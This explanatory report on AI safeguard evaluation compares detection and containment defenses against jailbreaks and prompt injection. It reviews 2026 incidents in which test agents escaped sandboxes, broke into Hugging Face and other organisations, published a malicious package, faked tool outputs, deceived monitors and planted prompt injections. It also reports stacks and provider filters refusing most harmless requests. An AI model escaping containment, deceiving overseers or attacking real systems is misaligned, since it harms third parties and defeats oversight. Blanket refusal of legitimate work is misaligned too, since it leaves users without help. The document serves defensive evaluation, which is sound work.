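Suppose a thief wants to make 100 fraudulent payments, and the bookkeeper has a filter and a judge that both read incoming email. For 80 of the payments, the thief can write one email that gets past the filter and a different email that gets past the judge. Both layers can be beaten on the same 80 payments, so by the first measure they have identical weaknesses. But suppose the emails that pass the filter are short and bland, and the judge stops all of them because they give no reason for the payment. If the filter also stops every email that passes the judge, the layers have no weakness in common by the second measure.

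Neither measure shows what happens when the thief writes emails to get past both layers at once. The thief might find a bland email with a convincing reason for 50 of the payments, or for none of them if the two requirements conflict. A layer may also change the text the next one receives, so their order can also affect the result.

The formula for the joint miss rate uses the second quantity, which is also what Yang measured. The loss formula needs the third.

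### Seven safeguards attacked separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on chat models, not agents. The attacker was the user, each attempt was a single message, and success meant getting a harmful answer. The models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, date from 2023. The results show how the three measures can diverge, but the rates may be quite different for a current agent.

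The seven safeguards were a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the chat model's internal activations, two filters based on text statistics, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The main attack searched for combinations of stock sentences to put around each of 100 harmful requests. In the second attack, a language model read the chat model's reply and revised the prompt it had written.

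They first ran the main attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards. Pairs of runs agreed on which requests succeeded, with an average φ of 0.62. With no safeguards, this agreement must have another source, such as some requests being easier than others.

When each safeguard was attacked separately, the highest φ for any pair was 0.646. That is only 0.026 above the level with no safeguards, and the three estimates of that level differed by up to 0.094, so no pair measurably exceeded it. A φ near 0.62 is still far from zero, so this isn't evidence that the safeguards fail independently, but the experiment can't show that similarities between them cause the agreement. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that excluded the guard model.

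On identical inputs, the correlation (φ) between one text filter and one probe was exactly 1, because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of them. Under attack, these safeguards detect almost nothing, but an owner who saw only the correlations might conclude that they detect the same things.

The natural way to estimate an attacker's success rate against the whole stack is to attack each safeguard separately and take the share of requests that got past every one. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, that estimate was 47%, but the attack on the six combined succeeded 57% of the time. The best of the six on its own allowed 65%, so combining them reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points the estimate implied.

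Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search probably explains part of it. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, and the joint miss rate formula with a φ of 0.62 implies that two such runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The estimate for the pair of probes was also about 67%, but the pair let 75% through when assembled. Two safeguards that did nothing would produce about the same gap, because the estimate leaves out requests on which one of the two searches failed by chance. Whatever the cause, the estimate was too low in every comparison large enough to show a difference, so an evaluator has to attack the assembled stack to find out how well it works.

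The guard model reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, which made it look like the one safeguard worth keeping. The second attack still succeeded 19% of the time, even though it made about 24 attempts per request instead of 720, apparently because the guard classified its rewritten requests as harmless. An owner who used 3% in the loss formula and then faced the second attacker would underestimate the loss by a factor of six.

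The guard's contribution changed even more than its miss rate. The second attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards, and adding the guard lowered that by just 3 percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed defend the guard by pointing out that 81% of these attempts failed against it, but 78% failed without it. The comparison may slightly understate the guard's effect, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already been tried on the unprotected model.

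### False alarms in the assembled stack

The assembled stack of seven also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. In those tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one safeguard. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. An owner who assumed independent refusals would have expected 81.

This gap probably comes from an interaction between the system prompt and the voting method. The system prompt changes how the model responds to every input, and the voting method then runs the model on altered copies of each input, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Luck in the search can't explain the gap, because nobody searches for the best harmless prompt.

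On another 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with an estimate of 90%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Vicuna refused some of them even without safeguards. Llama-2 with all seven safeguards refused every harmless prompt in both sets. None of the 300 attack attempts on that stack succeeded, but any model that refuses every prompt would get the same result.

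### Searching containment for gaps

A more persuasive email can't get a payment to a stranger through a check against a list of approved payees, but an attacker can still look for a harmful payment that the list permits or a payment tool that the check doesn't cover.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both points. Its agents are built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole output in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. At each step, software rules out tools, recipients and other values that a policy forbids. The policy is based on the user's request and fixed before the agent reads any outside text.

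They attacked these agents in AgentDojo's four environments with a search method taken from Nasr and colleagues, allowing 100 attempts per scenario. Attacks on the undefended agents succeeded more often as the number of attempts grew. A prompt-based guardrail failed in some scenarios in three environments. No attack succeeded in any environment when people had checked the policies. When a language model wrote the policies and nobody checked them, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, more than with fixed attacks, and in none elsewhere. Both sets of policies were enforced in the same way, so the attacker must have found actions that the unchecked policies wrongly allowed.

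The zero result is good evidence that rewording an attack doesn't defeat a sound policy, because the same kind of search did defeat the prompt-based guardrail. It is weaker evidence about gaps in a policy, since AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goal in advance. If the goal is to pay a stranger and the policy forbids paying strangers, the attacker can change the wording, but causing some other harm that the policy permits doesn't count as a success. With checked policies, the agents completed moderately fewer banking tasks.

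Progent uses a language model to update its permission rules, and Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tried to exploit this in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They wrote an attack that made the harmful action look like a necessary and authorised step. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

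An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one handwritten template, a small agent model and eight user tasks in each of three environments. In one environment, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Their company builds security tools of this kind. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

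Sometimes the agent itself creates the weakness that an attacker exploits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL, which plans a task before reading outside data. With CaMeL's data rules switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded. In another case, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tool ran. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

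Whether a defence follows fixed rules may matter as much as whether it is containment or detection. In the secret-extraction study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a fixed filter on the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This filter is a form of detection, because it has to recognise the secret in an answer. But its owner knows in advance what it must look for, which isn't possible for a filter that has to recognise every future attack.

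### What a fair test would hold equal

The rates above 90% for detection can't be fairly compared with the 2.6% for Progent because the attackers were not equally strong. Those facing detection had automated searches, confidence scores and hundreds of human competitors, while the attacker facing Progent had a single template. The test by Cardei and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison because it used one search method against both a guardrail and an enforced policy, although the attacker could not see the policy.

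A fair test would give the attacker the same knowledge, number of attempts and feedback against both kinds of defence. In the bookkeeper example, the thief would see the payee list in one test and the judge's instructions in the other. Both tests should also use the same agent model, and it should complete the same share of harmless tasks in each. Narisetty and colleagues would also count how often a defence requires the user's approval, since each request is a chance for the attacker to deceive the user.

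The attacker should also be free to choose the goal, and the evaluator should measure the money lost rather than success at one fixed action. Otherwise the payee list would get a perfect score for blocking payments to strangers, even if the attacker had the agent email out the price list instead.

The tests also have to run live, because an attacker can't adapt to a recording. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) scores Progent by applying Progent's rules to recorded runs. This is quick and treats every defence alike, but it can't show what the agent or the attacker would have tried after a rule blocked a call. It also can't test CaMeL, which replaces the agent's whole loop.

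Even in a fair test, a total spending limit at the bank would cap the loss from any attacker, so the evaluator would only have to search for ways around the limit. A judge doesn't cap the loss, and a failed search shows only that this attacker didn't find a way through in this many attempts.

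## Detection and containment in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing searched for and found a way around the limits of their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since confirmed that agents under test acted against real people or organisations. All of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's task is to attack a simulated target. The incidents also show how long people took to notice that a layer of defence had failed, which most experiments do not.

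| Incident | Containment | Detection | What limited the harm | When the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | In place, but the agents got around it | Alerts from two weeks before; production safeguards off | Hugging Face's own detection and response | 9 days after the first break-in |
| Four Anthropic incidents, the earliest in January | Internet access left on by mistake | Production safeguards off; no live monitoring | One model stopped; a software registry removed a malicious package | Up to about 7 months later |
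| Google, May | Internet access left on by mistake | No known alarm | The model stopped, after gaining access | About 2 months later |
| AISI, July 25–28 | Internet access left on deliberately | Misuse filters off; network monitoring on | A person rejected malicious code; AISI staff intervened | Within days |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agent could install software packages through a shared internal service, and network controls restricted other outbound traffic. A security tool monitored the research network. OpenAI had left off the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer that protect its customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

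The shared service weakened both the sandbox and the network controls, because every agent could reach it and it had flaws that nobody knew about. On July 9, the network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet, and the agent then got out through the service. Agents also used the service as a message board, so a discovery made in one sandbox spread to the others. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated and estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

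OpenAI detected the agents' activity early enough to have prevented what followed. Around May 26, a team there noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, the security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders following up another alert found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8.

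The first break-in at Hugging Face came on July 11, two weeks after the June alert. That left ample time to act, so the response failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the messages between agents were significant.

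Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model separates real threats from noise in security signals. The company closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories.

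Hugging Face published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received its next alert on July 19, about a new intrusion into its own systems, and began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the connection. OpenAI might have taken longer to make the link without Hugging Face's investigation.

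The July 19 intrusion also showed how containment and detection could fail together. The 956 secrets the agents read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool, and the agents could have used these to interfere with detection. Some agents had already tried to falsify records. Greenblatt reports false tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, although those the investigators saw were crude, easily noticed tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

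When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack logs for their investigation, the providers' safeguards wrongly blocked the requests because the logs looked like an attack. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system.

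A misconfiguration had left internet access on, so these models didn't have to defeat a boundary. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but it did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic had also left its production classifiers off, and nobody was monitoring the logs as the tests ran, so the only remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement.

In one case, an internal research model broke into a company's application, identified the company as unrelated to the test, and ended its attack. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. A single incident can therefore make a layer of defence look much more reliable than it is.

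In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, far faster than any of the companies running the tests acted, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to enter the company's database.

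Anthropic identified the first six runs on July 24, about three months after the earliest of them. The two organisations it had reached by its July disclosure had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found the January run among transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, takes the missed case as a warning that a clean audit means little unless the auditor can show that the records were complete.

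### What the Irregular cases had in common

One outside company, Irregular, built all of Anthropic's affected tests. Meta said in a statement quoted by The News that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed a case from an Irregular test, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google's case followed in September. Raftari describes Gemini entering three organisations' systems with one guessed password and credentials that others had exposed publicly, but relies on press reports because Google has published no technical account.

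Four developers had incidents with the same supplier, which suggests a common cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the cases disclosed by August to a single test scenario in which the fictional target had the same name as a real web domain and internet access was on. Some models attacked the real domain instead of the simulated target.

The matching name explains only some of the cases. It fits one of Google's three incidents and Anthropic's most serious one, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. But Anthropic reports that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the January run came from another challenge. Unintended internet access is the cause that Anthropic, Meta and Google all report. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agents used the same route out.

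For estimating how often containment fails, these four cases are therefore closer to one failure observed several times than to four independent failures. The Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident are separate, because OpenAI's agents defeated a boundary in the first and AISI had deliberately turned on internet access in the second. ComplexDiscovery also warns against treating the year's incidents as one repeated failure. Its examples include a test in which an overly broad list of permitted sites let Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetch the answers from GitHub.

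Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This figure doesn't measure how often models stay within bounds when containment is missing, because it doesn't show how many of those simulations had both internet access and a real target that an agent might mistake for its assigned one.

The incidents were so rare that even a good monitor's alarms would have been mostly false, which helps explain why nobody noticed them. Agents in these tests are instructed to attack systems, so ordinary security tools flag most of what they do. A monitor has to recognise an attack on the wrong target, often after hundreds of steps, among thousands of attacks on the intended one.

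### The UK tests with the internet on

AISI deliberately left containment open in its tests, with internet access on and misuse filters off, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI traces all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent failures.

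The agents' actions included creating fake identities, sending deceptive emails and planting prompt injections. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American reports that the project's human maintainer rejected the code.

Human review succeeded here, unlike in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. The maintainer was examining a stranger's contribution to a project they were responsible for, which probably encourages more suspicion than a request from one's own assistant. But a single rejection is very little evidence of how often reviewers succeed. One rejection in one attempt is compatible with a miss rate as high as 79%, by the formula used earlier for runs with no successful attack.

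General network monitoring alerted AISI to unusual traffic, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the activity stretched over four days. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of AISI's runs, and Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 0.004% of its runs. These figures can't be used to compare the two organisations' safeguards, because AISI included failed attempts and gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins among runs where the model might have had internet access.

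### Replaying the incidents with safeguards on

OpenAI and Anthropic later checked whether the safeguards they had left off would have helped. Anthropic ran three of these safeguards on records of its first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
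| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the run |

The cyber classifiers' perfect result overstates their usefulness, because they triggered on the test's instructions, which call for an attack. They would have stopped every legitimate run too, which is why Anthropic does not use them in these tests.

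Auto mode's classifier did badly on the research model, possibly because the classifier is instructed to allow hacking exercises. The monitor flagged that model only after the model had noticed and described the harm it was doing.

The most worrying result is that the monitor flagged only 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. This was a common-cause failure, because the same false belief undermined both the model's judgement and the monitor. The improvement without the reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's reasoning from auto mode's classifier.

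OpenAI's results are more favourable. In preliminary tests, its production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also claims its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

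No outsider has confirmed these claims. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation. Both developers also knew what behaviour to look for. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them after the incidents to detect this kind of escape. Paging the security team would have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the run, which OpenAI's staff had decided against in June.

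### Why incidents cannot supply miss rates

Calculating a layer's miss rate requires counting the attempts it stopped, but stopped attempts rarely become incidents. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6 and the refused connection on July 9. These are on record only because later attempts succeeded and investigators went back through the logs. Containment failed or was missing in every case described here, partly because attempts that are contained rarely become incidents, so these cases are not evidence that containment fails more often than detection.

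The conditions were also unusual. The agents had instructions to attack, a long time to work, and few of the safeguards that customers' agents have. Some had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The bookkeeper's agent has much less reason to probe its own network.

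Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved, and their accounts have changed. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, and wrote that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It now considers that claim too strong, because Claude had ignored considerable evidence that the targets were real. According to Raftari, Google did not disclose its case at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents. The Decoder reports that they would assess, among other things, whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes.

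### Isolation, monitoring and pauses

Developers have mostly responded by strengthening both kinds of layer. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, and is isolating or replacing the shared services that could offer a way around them. This addresses the weakness that the July agents used. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so it mainly needed to check that they were. According to Raftari, it now validates environments before testing begins. Irregular plans to recheck the names of fictional companies before each run, because someone may register a matching domain at any time.

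OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents first reached the internet more than three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, but too late for the PyPI package, which 15 systems ran in about an hour. Anthropic's new live monitors are better suited to fast harm because they block suspicious tool calls and can end a task without waiting for a person.

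OpenAI's monitors read the models' reasoning as well as their actions. That should work well against agents like those in July, which openly described their attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. It could fail against a model that has concluded it is in a simulation, since Anthropic's monitor failed against such a model.

Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found signs of internet access, and OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model involved on July 25. A pause prevents all harm from the paused activity while it lasts, but its benefit afterward depends on what changes in the meantime. During a two-day pause in early July, OpenAI fixed the known flaws but left the agents connected to the same shared service, and they were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

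Clearer instructions are an easier remedy. When Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 from several points in its incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. That fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user's message prohibited access. Instructions still can't replace a network rule that blocks the connection.

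Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. An evaluator running such a test can't isolate the agent completely. A short list of permitted addresses would still limit where the agent could go, and live monitoring could block some attacks on those addresses.
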